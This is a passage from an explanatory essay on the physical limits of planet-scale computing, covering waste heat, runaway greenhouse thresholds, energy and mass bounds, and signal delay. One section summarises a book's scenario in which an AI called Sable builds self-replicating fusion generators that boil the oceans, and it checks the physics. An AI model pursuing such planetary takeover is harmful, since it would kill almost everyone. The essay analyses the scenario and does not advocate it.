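The formula underestimates the warming from larger amounts of heat, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which strengthens the greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe. The formula gave 0.36 kelvin of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. The gap may be wider for the whole planet. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts per square metre. The formula gives 1.2 kelvin of warming for that amount, but climate scientists' central estimate is about 3.

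### How steam limits cooling

With enough extra heat, the formula fails completely. Most of the radiation that escapes from a very moist atmosphere comes from a high layer with little vapour above it to absorb the radiation. When the surface warms and more of the ocean evaporates, the new vapour enters the air below this layer, and the layer's temperature hardly changes. The planet therefore radiates no more than before, even though its surface is hotter.

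*The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) puts this maximum at 290 to 310 watts per square metre, although a planet whose air still contains a lot of nitrogen can exceed it for a while. If Earth has to lose more heat than this, the oceans evaporate and the surface keeps warming until it reaches about 1,400 kelvin. It then glows in the near infrared, which water vapour does not block well.

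Earth now emits 239 watts per square metre, so it could shed only another 51 to 71. Over the whole surface, that is 2.6 to 3.6 × 10^16 watts, or about 1,400 to 1,900 times present energy use. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) cites a model with a maximum of 276 watts per square metre, which would reduce the margin to about 1,000 times present use. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013) reports a threshold of 375 watts per square metre of incoming sunlight from a three-dimensional climate model, compared with 340 today. Both figures include sunlight that the planet reflects, so the difference between them does not directly give the margin for waste heat.

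Goldblatt and Watson think carbon dioxide alone is unlikely to trigger a full runaway, though they warn that the physics of hot, steamy atmospheres is poorly understood. Carbon dioxide warms the surface, but the planet still has to radiate only as much energy as it absorbs from the Sun. New heat, such as that from fusion plants, is more dangerous in this respect because it increases the amount the planet has to radiate. Astronomers already count a planet's internal heat towards this total. For example, in *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon*, Kane and Miles (2026) add the heat that tides generate inside a planet to the starlight it absorbs, and use 295 watts per square metre as the threshold for a runaway.

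### New heat and sunlight

Solar panels add less heat than fusion or fission plants of the same power. Most of the sunlight that strikes a panel would have warmed the ground anyway, and electricity only moves that heat to wherever somebody uses it. Wind and hydroelectric power also come from sunlight that Earth has already absorbed. The extra heat from a panel comes from sunlight that the ground would have reflected. If panels reflect a fraction Aₚ of the light and supply a power P, Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

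P × (A − Aₚ)/(1 − Aₚ).

Perfectly black and efficient solar panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for every watt they supplied, while a fusion plant adds at least one watt. If the panels captured all the sunlight that reaches Earth, they would supply 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and the planet would absorb 340 watts per square metre, which is above Kane and Miles's threshold.

Panels would have to float above the clouds to capture all the sunlight reaching Earth, because clouds and air reflect about three-quarters of the light that Earth sends back to space. Covering the entire surface with panels on the ground would add about 23 watts per square metre of heat, which the simple formula converts to 7 kelvin of warming, and would supply at most 9 × 10^16 watts.

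Energy beamed down from solar collectors in space adds heat to Earth, since that sunlight would otherwise have missed it. A sunshade would reduce the heat Earth absorbs. If it blocked all sunlight, fusion reactors could release 1.2 × 10^17 watts while keeping the planet at its present temperature, but plants would die.

### The "Kelvin limit"

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a paper dated 20 April, define the "Kelvin limit" as the point at which waste heat raises Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water at sea level. They start with a world energy demand of 633 × 10^18 joules a year, or 2.0 × 10^13 watts, and let it grow exponentially at a rate r. Treating all of it as new heat, they find that Earth reaches the limit after k/r years, where

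k = ln[(absorbed sunlight/present demand) × ((373/T₀)⁴ − 1)]

and T₀ is the starting temperature. They calculate that k is about 10. The limit is then 1,000 years away at 1 per cent growth, 333 years at 3 per cent, and 67 years at 15 per cent, roughly the recent growth rate of electricity demand from AI.

Their value of k implies a starting temperature of about 254 kelvin, the temperature Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 kelvin and keeping the greenhouse effect fixed halves the power needed to reach the limit, from 4.4 × 10^17 to 2.2 × 10^17 watts. At 15 per cent annual growth, reaching the limit then takes 62 years, only five fewer than before.

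The growth assumption matters more, because the 67-year figure applies AI's growth rate to all energy use from the start, although AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. If data centres' power use grew by 15 per cent a year from its 2025 level of 55 gigawatts, it would take about a century to reach 2.2 × 10^17 watts, four million times as much. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that energy prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data could slow the growth.

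A simulation in the same paper does not include this limit. In it, fusion power grows until about 2200, when the oceans run out of deuterium, the heavy hydrogen used as fuel. If use of a fuel grows by 15 per cent a year, the last year takes about 15 per cent of the original stock. Burning that share of the oceans' deuterium in a year would produce 7.5 × 10^22 watts. To radiate this much, Earth would have to be at about 7,000 kelvin, hotter than the surface of the Sun.

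The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) argues that 67 years is an upper bound, because Earth would become uninhabitable long before it reached 373 kelvin. It is right that Earth would become uninhabitable at a lower temperature, but slower growth would still delay the date. Balbi and Lingam cite studies suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 kelvin could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 kelvin could make large areas too hot for placental mammals, including humans. By the simple formula, 6 kelvin of warming takes 1.0 × 10^16 watts and 12 kelvin takes 2.2 × 10^16 watts. Nachtrieb and Smith's fastest case reaches these levels after 42 and 47 years, and passes the runaway threshold after about 50.

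Serious danger therefore begins below the limit of 373 kelvin, but the paper's broader point about exponential growth is sound. Balbi and Lingam also find that Earth-like planets lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years at 1 per cent growth. Both results depend on the growth continuing for centuries.

### The 6.5-year countdown

Two papers from 2026 claim that waste heat from AI is a much more urgent problem. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) correctly distinguish solar and wind power from fossil fuels and nuclear reactors, which add new heat. They also say that Earth is already close to the maximum heat it can radiate. They give no figure for this maximum, and by Goldblatt and Watson's range, Earth could radiate at least 20 per cent more than it does today.

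Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, start from the claim that Earth is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming. They multiply this by a heat capacity of 4.76 × 10^23 joules per degree, mostly that of the upper ocean, to get a remaining heat allowance of 1.42 × 10^23 joules. Earth absorbs 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year more than it radiates, and at that rate the allowance would last 6.5 years.

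Most of this yearly gain, which Zhu and Zhu call "un-emitted waste heat", is solar energy that greenhouse gases have kept from escaping. They acknowledge that carbon emissions are its main driver. All human energy use releases about 6 × 10^20 joules of heat a year, equal to less than 3 per cent of the gain, and data centres release heat equal to less than 0.01 per cent of it. Removing all the direct heat from data centres would lengthen the countdown by about five hours.

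The sequel also suggests that uncontrolled AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. Even the five-year figure would require AI to release an average of 2 × 10^14 watts from the start, about eleven times humanity's energy use and 3,700 times the power that data centres drew in 2025.

The heat capacity is also questionable because it implies warming of almost half a degree per decade. Recent warming has been closer to a quarter of a degree per decade, partly because the deep ocean takes up heat. There is also no good evidence for the paper's assumption that the global ecosystem collapses at 1.5 °C. Governments chose that figure as a target because the risks grow with warming. The countdown is a rough estimate of when greenhouse warming might pass the target, and it shows almost nothing about heat from computers.

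### Boiling the oceans

The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* summarizes a scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the scenario, an AI called Sable builds tiny fusion generators that copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil as the planet heats to temperatures that only machines can withstand. In the same article, the roboticist Rodney Brooks dismisses the scenario because nobody knows how to build such an AI. His objection does not address whether the oceans could boil, which depends on energy.

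The oceans hold about 1.33 × 10^21 kilograms of water, at an average temperature of roughly 4 °C. It takes 0.38 megajoules to heat a kilogram to 100 °C and another 2.26 to evaporate it, so the total is

1.33 × 10^21 kg × 2.64 × 10^6 J/kg = 3.5 × 10^27 joules.

As the oceans boiled, the vapour would increase the pressure of the atmosphere and raise the boiling point, so they would not all boil away at 100 °C. Goldblatt and Watson calculate that some liquid would remain up to 647 kelvin (374 °C). Hotter water needs less heat to evaporate, so the total heat needed would be similar.

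Only fusion could supply this much energy from Earth's fuel. The coal, oil, gas and uranium in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates contain 6.4 × 10^23 joules, less than a five-thousandth of the energy needed. The deuterium in seawater could release 1.58 × 10^31 joules through fusion, enough to boil the oceans 4,500 times.

The table shows how long this would take if no heat escaped. The last column estimates how soon the surface would warm by 12 kelvin, using Zhu and Zhu's value for heat capacity.

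| New heat | Time to boil the oceans | Time to warm by 12 K |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 W | 1,100 years | 2 years |
| 10^18 W | 110 years | 2 months |
| 1.1 × 10^20 W | 1 year | 14 hours |

At 10^17 watts, some heat would escape. Earth would have to lose a total of 434 watts per square metre, but only about 300 could escape through the steam, so boiling the oceans would take closer to 1,600 years. Below about 3 × 10^16 watts, the planet could probably radiate all the heat and keep its oceans. Boiling the oceans in one year would take more than 900 times the power of all the sunlight Earth absorbs. Generators whose total output doubled every hour could grow from one watt to that level in under three days, if nothing else limited them.

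The claim that an AI's industry could boil the oceans is therefore consistent with physics, if the industry had fusion on this scale. Almost everyone would die early in the warming, before the oceans boiled, unless something else had already killed them.

It is less clear whether the machines could survive the resulting temperatures. Under a thick layer of steam, the surface would have to reach about 1,400 kelvin before the planet could radiate much more heat. The lava-planet paper cites models in which steam keeps the planet's radiation below 300 watts per square metre until the surface reaches 1,750 kelvin or more. Sandberg puts the maximum for machines made of ordinary molecules at around 1,000 kelvin, and cites simulations suggesting that molecular gears might begin to fail at 600 kelvin.

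The oceans could still absorb 3.5 × 10^27 joules of such an industry's waste heat before they evaporated completely. The industry would then have to remove the steam, raise its radiators above the steam, or use far less power.

### Why a machine might accept a hot surface

A hot surface can support more computing even though each erasure costs more energy. Dividing the σT⁴ watts that a square metre radiates by Landauer's minimum gives the greatest number of erasures per second:

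σT⁴/(kT ln 2) = σT³/(k ln 2).

At 300 kelvin, a square metre can carry away the heat from 1.6 × 10^23 erasures per second. This number is eight times as high at 600 kelvin and 37 times as high at 1,000 kelvin.

Running at 1,000 kelvin instead of 300 takes 123 times the power for 37 times the bit erasures, so each joule erases less than a third as many bits. A machine with plenty of fusion fuel but limited room for radiators would still gain by running hot, but one with a fixed supply of sunlight would do better to spread its heat over a larger, cooler area. The T³ rule is therefore a reason to heat a planet only if power is easier to get than radiating surface.

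### Radiators and the size of a hot sphere

Heat also limits how large a compact computer can be, because its volume grows faster than its surface. If every cubic metre of a sphere releases P watts, and the sphere cools only by radiation, Sandberg gives its maximum radius as

r = 3σT⁴/P.

A sphere that generates P watts of heat per cubic metre and radiates it all from its surface as a black body can have a radius of at most 170/P kilometres at a surface temperature of 1,000 kelvin, or 22/P kilometres at 600 kelvin. A human brain releases about 14,600 watts per cubic metre. At that rate, the maximum radius is 12 metres at 1,000 kelvin and 9 centimetres at 300 kelvin. An Earth-sized sphere at 1,000 kelvin could release no more than 0.027 watts per cubic metre.

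Sandberg's formula assumes that heat reaches the surface easily, but conduction alone would be far too slow. If a diamond sphere with a radius of 100 kilometres released the 1.7 watts per cubic metre that the formula allows at 1,000 kelvin, its centre would have to be more than a million degrees hotter than its surface for conduction to carry the heat out. Any machine of this size would need coolant flowing through it.

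A nearly reversible machine could be much larger. Suppose it stores 10^18 bits per cubic metre and erases each bit once every million seconds, only to correct errors. If each erasure released Landauer's minimum heat at 300 kelvin, heat would not limit the machine's size until its radius was about three times Earth's distance from the Sun, and gravity would limit it much sooner.

Sandberg calls a sphere the worst shape for cooling. He suggests pumping coolant to extended radiators, or connecting a planet by pipes to a ring of large radiator sails in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up. A thin sheet radiates from both sides, so getting rid of 10^17 watts at 300 kelvin would take sheets with a total area of about a fifth of Earth's surface. At 1,000 kelvin, it would take less than a five-hundredth. Sails at that height would also avoid the problem of steam. Even if they radiated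 equally in all directions, less than 1 per cent of the heat would strike Earth.

Earth can cool only by radiation and already sheds more than 10^17 watts, so radiation can remove heat on a planetary scale. Zhu and Zhu object that it is an inefficient way to cool computers in space, since a vacuum cannot carry heat away as air or water does. The large radiators this requires are a real engineering burden.

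Moving the heat to the sails would be harder than radiating it. If the coolant were water that warmed by 100 kelvin on each trip, removing 10^17 watts would require pumping about 1,200 times the flow of the Amazon up to orbit and back. It would probably be easier to build the computers beside the radiators, using matter removed from a planet.

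## How much computation Earth's mass and energy would yield

Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, estimated that a computer with the mass of the Earth could process no more than about 10^93 bits in a period equal to the Earth's age. He multiplied 2 × 10^47 bits per second per gram by 6 × 10^27 grams and by the Earth's age in seconds, taking the age as 10^9 to 10^10 years. The longer age gives 4 × 10^92 bits, which he rounded up. Modern values give almost the same total. The Margolus–Levitin bound allows an Earth-mass computer 3.2 × 10^75 operations per second, or 4.6 × 10^92 operations over 4.5 billion years.

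Even this machine could not complete some simple-sounding tasks. Suppose it has to find the best setting of a row of on-off switches by trying every combination, with one operation per trial. In 4.5 billion years, about the age of the Earth, it could try every combination of 307 switches but not 308, because each added switch doubles the number of combinations. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 cells has as many possible combinations as 10,000 switches. Bremermann used the same reasoning to argue that evolution cannot have found good combinations of 10,000 genes by trying them all.

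His limit applies to a self-contained machine whose mass includes its power supply. In a separate passage on heat, he noted that each bit uses at least kT ln 2 of energy, and more if the machine signals with high-frequency quanta. An efficient computer should therefore use many slow channels instead of a few fast ones. He did not apply this analysis to the Earth example, where it changes the answer enormously.

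### Totals for the whole planet

Operations, erasures and FLOPs are different units, so the table gives them separate columns.

| Case | Calculation | Operations per second | Erasures per second | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's mass-energy at the Margolus–Levitin bound | 4 × 5.4 × 10^41 J ÷ 6.63 × 10^-34 J s | 3 × 10^75 | – | – |
| Earth's atoms, one bit each | 10^40 per kg × 6.0 × 10^24 kg | 6 × 10^64 | – | – |
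| Absorbed sunlight, at 300 K | 1.2 × 10^17 W ÷ 2.9 × 10^-21 J | – | 4 × 10^37 | – |
| Surface glowing at 1,000 K | 2.9 × 10^19 W ÷ 9.6 × 10^-21 J | – | 3 × 10^39 | – |
| H100 chips over the whole surface | 6.3 × 10^17 chips × 2 × 10^15 | – | – | 1 × 10^33 |
| Rubin data centres using all absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10^17 W ÷ 1.4 × 10^-13 J | – | – | 9 × 10^29 |
| All human brains | 8.3 × 10^9 people × 10^15 | – | – | 8 × 10^24 |
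| Installed AI chips, early 2026 | 1.7 × 10^7 chips × 2 × 10^15 | – | – | 3 × 10^22 |

The first row is a bound, and the second is an estimate that scales up Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter. Neither includes any limit on heat.

The two erasure rows assume that the machine uses all its power to erase bits at Landauer's minimum. The sunlight row also assumes that every absorbed watt reaches the computers, but ordinary solar panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. The machine in the 1,000-kelvin row requires 240 times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun, so it needs another source of energy.

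Converting erasures into FLOPs requires assumptions about the machine. At Forethought's figure of ten erasures per 8-bit FLOP, absorbed sunlight would support 4 × 10^36 FLOP per second. If fast, reliable gates need 1.9 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP, it would support 6 × 10^33 FLOP per second.

### Today's chips and human brains

The unit for installed computing is the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit operations per second. One H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports an estimate from Stanford University's AI Index of 17.1 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, or 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP per second.

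*Compute & Hardware* uses a conversion that would halve this total. It counts 4 million H100-equivalents as 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, or 10^15 each, which is the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that 8-bit computing power grows 2.6 times a year, and at that pace the total would have doubled by October 2026. Li finds that the capacity to run AI models grew faster, by 4.6 times in one year, so a count of FLOPs leaves out part of what makes newer chips useful.

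The chips in the Stanford estimate could perform 3 × 10^24 elementary operations per second, assuming about 100 gate operations per 8-bit FLOP. *Bit operations*, a blog post written shortly after GPT-4 appeared, put the total for all computers on Earth at around 10^22. The post may have counted operations differently, but the number of AI chips has grown so fast since then that its figure is out of date whichever way they are counted.

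If computer chips covered the whole planet, they would melt. An H100 has an area of 8.1 square centimetres and uses up to 700 watts, so H100s laid edge to edge over the Earth would release 4.4 × 10^20 watts at full power. To radiate that much, the surface would have to be at about 2,000 kelvin, which is above silicon's melting point of 1,687 kelvin. Sunlight could also power only a small fraction of these chips. A data centre draws roughly twice the power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so each H100 needs 1,400 watts. All the sunlight the Earth absorbs would run about 9 × 10^13 H100s, whose silicon would cover 70,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland.

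Newer chips perform more computation with the same power. Rubin data centres running on all the sunlight Earth absorbs would perform 9 × 10^29 FLOP per second, 25 million times the installed total. If the installed total grew 2.6 times a year, it would reach that level in about 18 years. The growth rate will almost certainly fall long before then, because reaching that level would take millions of times the power that AI uses today.

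The estimate for brains is much less certain than the one for chips. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime learning takes 10^24 FLOP, or about 10^15 FLOP per second over thirty years. If so, all living people together compute about 240 times as much as the installed AI chips. But brains do not perform floating-point arithmetic, and other estimates differ from this one by a factor of ten or more.

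### The gap of 38 orders of magnitude

The Margolus–Levitin bound allows 8 × 10^37 times as many operations as sunlight allows erasures. This factor is the product of two others.

The Earth's mass-energy totals 5.4 × 10^41 joules, while the planet absorbs 1.2 × 10^17 joules of sunlight each second. At that rate, the Sun would need 4.5 × 10^24 seconds, or 1.4 × 10^17 years, to deliver as much energy as the Earth's mass contains. That is about ten million times the age of the universe.

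The other comes from comparing energy that a machine keeps with energy that it loses. A joule that stays in the machine allows 6 × 10^33 operations in every second. A joule that leaves as heat at 300 kelvin pays for 3.5 × 10^20 erasures and is then gone. The ratio for one second is 1.7 × 10^13, and

4.5 × 10^24 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 8 × 10^37.

*On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context* divides a stock of energy by Landauer's minimum to find how many bits it could erase. By this formula, the Earth's entire mass-energy would be enough for 1.9 × 10^62 erasures at 300 kelvin. A machine that erased a bit at every step and ran at the Margolus–Levitin bound of 3 × 10^75 operations per second would use up that energy in 6 × 10^-14 seconds. A machine could sustain that rate only if it lost almost no energy.

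The gap between the sunlight and mass-energy limits matters less for some tasks, such as exhaustive search, than its size suggests. In 4.5 billion years, absorbed sunlight would power 6 × 10^54 erasures, enough to try every setting of 181 on-off switches at one erasure per trial. The mass-energy limit allows 8 × 10^37 times as many erasures, which raises the number of switches by only 126, to 307. For a task that divides into separate pieces of fixed size, such as simulating brains, the amount of work possible would increase by the full factor.

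### Where the energy could come from

Forethought estimates how much power an economy on Earth could give to AI. It assumes that solar power on Earth could increase energy capture about 3,000-fold, half the figure obtained by counting all absorbed sunlight, and that AI's share of electricity could rise a hundredfold, from 0.1–0.3 per cent to 10–30 per cent. Together, these increases would allow AI about 300,000 times as much power.

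The starting share has since risen. Business Today reports that AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, or around 0.8 per cent of the world's electricity. That share could grow only about 12 to 36 times before reaching Forethought's range. The room for growth would then be 36,000 to 110,000 times, still more than four orders of magnitude.

Known coal, oil, gas and uranium contain about 6.4 × 10^23 joules, enough to replace the sunlight Earth absorbs for two months. The deuterium in the oceans contains 1.58 × 10^31 joules, enough for about four million years. It would last about 17,000 years if used at 2.9 × 10^19 watts, the power Earth's surface would radiate at 1,000 kelvin. Heat from Earth's interior would add little, because it reaches the surface at only about 5 × 10^13 watts.

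Most of the planet is useless as nuclear fuel. Iron nuclei are among the most tightly bound, so neither splitting nor fusing them releases energy. Oxygen, magnesium and silicon could in principle fuse into iron, but this happens only at billions of kelvin, in massive stars near the end of their lives. Fusing all of the Earth's supply would release only about 0.04 per cent of the planet's mass-energy.

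No known process releases the rest in bulk. Antimatter could, but the Earth has no natural deposits of it, and making it takes at least as much energy as it later returns. A tiny black hole could in theory, but nobody has observed one or knows how to make one, and it would be hard to feed because it would be smaller than a proton.

### How much matter a computer needs

A computer that runs on sunlight would need very little of the Earth's mass. If each logic device contained a billion atoms and erased a billion bits per second, reaching 4 × 10^37 erasures per second would take 4 × 10^28 devices. Their total mass would be about 1.9 billion tonnes, roughly the amount of steel the world makes in a year. Power supplies, wiring and cooling would increase this mass, probably by a large factor, but the Earth is about three trillion times as massive as the devices.

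Memory would not run out either. The Earth contains about 1.3 × 10^50 atoms, so it could store about 10^50 bits at one bit per atom. The sunlight machine would need almost 100,000 years to overwrite them all once. Bekenstein's bound for the Earth's mass and radius is 10^75 bits, but no arrangement of ordinary matter comes near it.

Scientific American's *How Much Information Can Earth Hold?* estimates that the planet already contains about 10^44 bits, most of them in living things, and calls this a small fraction of its capacity. The fraction is indeed small, but the estimate of 10^44 bits looks too high. All living things together contain fewer than 10^42 atoms, so each atom would have to carry dozens of bits.

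The composition of Earth's matter is a greater obstacle than the amount. The Earth is about 32 per cent iron, 30 per cent oxygen, 16 per cent silicon and 15 per cent magnesium by mass. Carbon makes up perhaps 0.07 per cent, and most of it is probably in the core. Drexler's designs for molecular machinery use stiff, diamond-like structures, which need a lot of carbon. Sandberg's figure for the density of molecular memory also assumes a material about as dense as diamond.

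The carbon near the surface, mostly in limestone and other sediments, totals roughly 10^20 kilograms, enough to cover the planet in a layer of diamond about 50 metres thick. A solar-powered machine built from carbon, using devices of the same size as before, would need only about a thousandth of the carbon in the air. A carbon shortage would therefore affect only designs that try to turn most of the planet into diamond-like machinery.

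Those designs would have to use rock and metal. Rock has strong chemical bonds. Breaking a silicon–oxygen bond takes about 450 kilojoules per mole, compared with 350 for a carbon–carbon bond. But silicon and oxygen atoms form different shapes than carbon atoms do, so a gear or switch designed for diamond would not work if they were simply substituted for the carbon. Engineers would need new designs, and nobody has shown that these would perform as well. Pure silicon is useful for chips, but extracting a kilogram of it from quartz takes at least 32 megajoules. Iron could be used for structures, wiring and magnetic memory.

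Composition has little effect on the bounds in the table. The Margolus–Levitin bound depends only on energy. A kilogram of average Earth contains about 2.2 × 10^25 atoms, so at one bit per atom it would store a little under half as much as a kilogram of diamond.

### Using the crust and dismantling the planet

Gravity holds the Earth together. For a sphere of uniform density, the energy needed to pull all its matter apart, called the gravitational binding energy, is

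3GM²/5R,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant, 6.67 × 10^-11 in standard units. This gives 2.2 × 10^32 joules for the Earth. The real value is about 2.5 × 10^32, because the dense core makes the planet harder to pull apart.

That is 42 megajoules per kilogram of the Earth's mass, close to the energy released by burning a kilogram of petrol, so the total is enormous only because the Earth is so massive. Even with no losses, all the sunlight that the Earth absorbs would take 66 million years to supply that total. The oceans' deuterium would supply about 6 per cent of it. The Sun's entire output would supply it in just over a week, but capturing that output would first require building collectors around the Sun.

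Building computers from surface material does not require overcoming this binding energy, because the matter stays on the planet. Splitting quartz into silicon and oxygen takes about 15 megajoules per kilogram. If that figure is typical of rock, breaking down the 1.9 billion tonnes for the sunlight machine would take as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in four minutes. Breaking down the whole crust, about 2.8 × 10^22 kilograms, would take as much as it absorbs in 110,000 years. These are minimum energies, and mining, refining and assembly would require additional energy.

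A machine could use all of the Earth's sunlight while leaving more than 99.9 per cent of the planet untouched. Covering the surface with computers would take far less energy than taking the planet apart. Both would be disastrous for anyone living on Earth, since people depend on the surface and the sunlight.

### When energy, heat or mass is the tightest limit

Energy is the first limit on a computer that uses ordinary gates and runs on sunlight. Cooling adds no further limit in this case, because the planet already radiates as much heat as it absorbs. The computer also uses only a tiny part of the available matter, so adding more would not help. It could increase its output only by collecting more light, running colder or erasing fewer bits per useful result.

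With fusion power, heat becomes the tightest limit on how fast the machine can compute. A black surface covering the whole Earth at 300 kelvin can radiate 2.3 × 10^17 watts, enough for 8 × 10^37 erasures per second, which is only twice the sunlight figure. Steam in the air would lower this rate. A hotter surface or radiators in orbit would raise it, but the machine would run out of fuel sooner.

Mass matters most for reversible machines, which can save energy by running many devices slowly. Suppose a device of a million atoms neither leaks energy nor erases bits. At a billion operations per second, it releases Landauer's minimum heat per operation, and at lower speeds it releases proportionally less. If such devices used the whole crust and all absorbed sunlight, each would perform about 230 operations per second. Together they would perform 2 × 10^44 operations per second, about four million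 times as many as ordinary gates could with the same power. The device is hypothetical, and even slight leakage would force each one to run faster and reduce the gain.

Using the whole planet instead of the crust would multiply the number of devices by about 170. Under the square-root rule for reversible devices at fixed power, the machine's total speed would rise only 13-fold, and each device would slow to about 18 operations per second. The total would still be far below the 6 × 10^64 operations per second in the table. Reaching that rate on sunlight alone would require each operation to release no more than 2 × 10^-48 joules, about 10^27 times less than Landauer's minimum. Heat therefore limits even a reversible machine to speeds far below the maximum its atoms allow.

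Thirteen times as much computing is a small return for energy that would take 66 million years of sunlight to collect. A stronger reason to dismantle a planet would be to spread its matter around the Sun, where it could catch light that misses the Earth. Forethought estimates that capturing the Sun's whole output would increase energy capture by a further factor of a billion.

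## Signal delay and the useful size of a single computer

Light takes about 42 milliseconds to cross the Earth's diameter of 12,742 kilometres. A processor with a 1-gigahertz clock completes a cycle every nanosecond, so it would complete about 42 million cycles while a signal crossed the planet. Real signals would probably take longer, since light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

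### The ratio of delay to cycle time

To measure how much delay matters, Sandberg uses the ratio

S = length / (signal speed × cycle time).

S is the number of cycles that pass while a signal crosses the machine. If S is below 1, every part can use the latest results from every other part. If S is far above 1, distant parts have to wait, work independently or use old information.

| System | Length | Signal speed | Cycle time | S |
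|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.1 m | 100 m/s | 1 ms | 1 |
| Chip | 1 cm | 3 × 10^7 m/s | 1 ns | 0.3 |
| Internet, slow cycle | 1,000 km | 3 × 10^8 m/s | 1 ms | 3 |
| Internet, computer clock | 1,000 km | 3 × 10^8 m/s | 1 ns | 3 million |
| Earth-sized machine | 12,742 km | 3 × 10^8 m/s | 1 ns | 42 million |

The figure for the chip comes from *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a blog post about hypothetical planet-sized computers. The post assumes that signals on a chip travel at a tenth of the speed of light. In 1999, Sandberg put S for a chip at 0.001 to 0.01. His figure of 3 for the internet is consistent with a cycle of one millisecond, but the computers on the network have cycles about a million times shorter.

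An Earth-sized machine would have an S of 1 only if it ran at about 24 cycles per second. A machine with nanosecond cycles can be at most 30 centimetres wide if a signal has to cross it in one cycle, or 15 centimetres if a reply also has to return in that cycle. Each switch must also be small enough for a signal to cross it within a cycle. Switches half as wide could run twice as fast, and eight times as many would fit in the same volume, allowing up to sixteen times as many operations per second.

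### Which tasks tolerate delay

Signal delay hardly affects a search that splits into independent parts. To try every combination of settings for a row of switches, a central computer could give each processor its own range of combinations and wait for one to report a success. Even on an Earth-sized machine, sending the instructions and returning the answer would add less than a tenth of a second.

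Simulations with local interactions also tolerate delay. A weather model divides the air into cells, and each cell's next state depends mainly on its neighbours. A processor that handles a cube of 1,000 cells on each side updates a billion cells but exchanges data with nearby processors for only the six million or so on the faces. Light travels about 900,000 times faster than sound, which carries pressure changes through the air. If each processor simulated the air directly above it, the delays would therefore become a problem only when the simulation ran about that many times faster than real weather.

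Signal delay is hardest to overcome in a long computation where each step depends on the one before. Suppose a program has to read a billion records scattered at random through an Earth-sized memory. Each record gives the location of the next, so extra processors would not help. Two random points in the planet are on average about 6,550 kilometres apart, or 22 milliseconds at the speed of light. Even if the program moved to each record instead of fetching it, it could read only about 46 records per second and would take about eight months.

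Most jobs mix divisible work with steps that must happen in order. Amdahl's law gives the greatest speed-up for such a job. If a fraction p of the work divides perfectly among N processors, the job runs

1/((1 − p) + p/N)

times as fast as on one processor. Suppose a job takes an hour on one processor and 99 per cent of it is divisible. A hundred processors would finish it about 50 times as fast, and a million almost 100 times as fast. No number of processors could do better than 100 times, because the other 1 per cent still takes 36 seconds.

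In a planet-sized computer, signal delay lowers this limit further. If all the processors must exchange results 10,000 times during the job, and each exchange crosses the Earth, the signals alone take seven minutes. The maximum speed-up then falls from 100-fold to less than eightfold. However, people with larger machines often run larger problems, and the divisible part may grow much faster than the rest.

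### Why wiring fills a large machine

The links between processors also take up space. If a machine doubles in width, it has room for eight times as many processors. If each processor keeps the same number of long links, there are eight times as many links and each is twice as long, so their total volume grows sixteenfold. The ratio of link volume to processor volume therefore grows in proportion to the machine's width.

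Sandberg works this out for a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Each node is 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in one of its picosecond cycles, and has a volume of 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres. It has 100 links, of which only one in a hundred is long. Since each link joins two nodes, there is half a long link per node. A long link averages 1.33 times the radius, or 12,000 kilometres, and has a cross-section of 10^-14 square metres. The volume of long links per node is

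0.5 × 1.2 × 10^7 m × 10^-14 m² = 6 × 10^-8 m³,

about 2,200 times the volume of the node. In Sandberg's design, the nodes form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick around an interior full of links.

With the same parts, the ratio would be about 1,600 to 1 for a sphere the size of the Earth and 1 to 1 for a sphere with a radius of 4 kilometres. The layer of nodes is almost equally thick in any planet-sized machine of this kind, so doubling the radius gives about four times as many nodes instead of eight. The blog post finds a similar pattern for coolant pipes, which in a large machine leave a computing volume that grows only with the square of the radius.

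Sandberg's links are a tenth of a micrometre across. An ordinary glass fibre has a cross-section about a million times larger, but it can carry a trillion bits per second, while Sandberg considers only a million bits per second for each link. A million links could therefore share one fibre, and the ratio would stay roughly the same. A million bits per second is little for a node that switches a trillion times per second, and nodes that exchanged more data over long distances would need even more wiring.

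### Delay in AI training

Training an AI model involves work that can be split up and two sequences of steps that must run in order. Each layer of the model needs the output of the layer before it, and each training step needs the parameters (the numbers the model learns) as adjusted by the previous step. In ordinary training, as *Agora* (2026) describes it, many copies of the model process different data, then stop at every step to combine their results and apply the same update.

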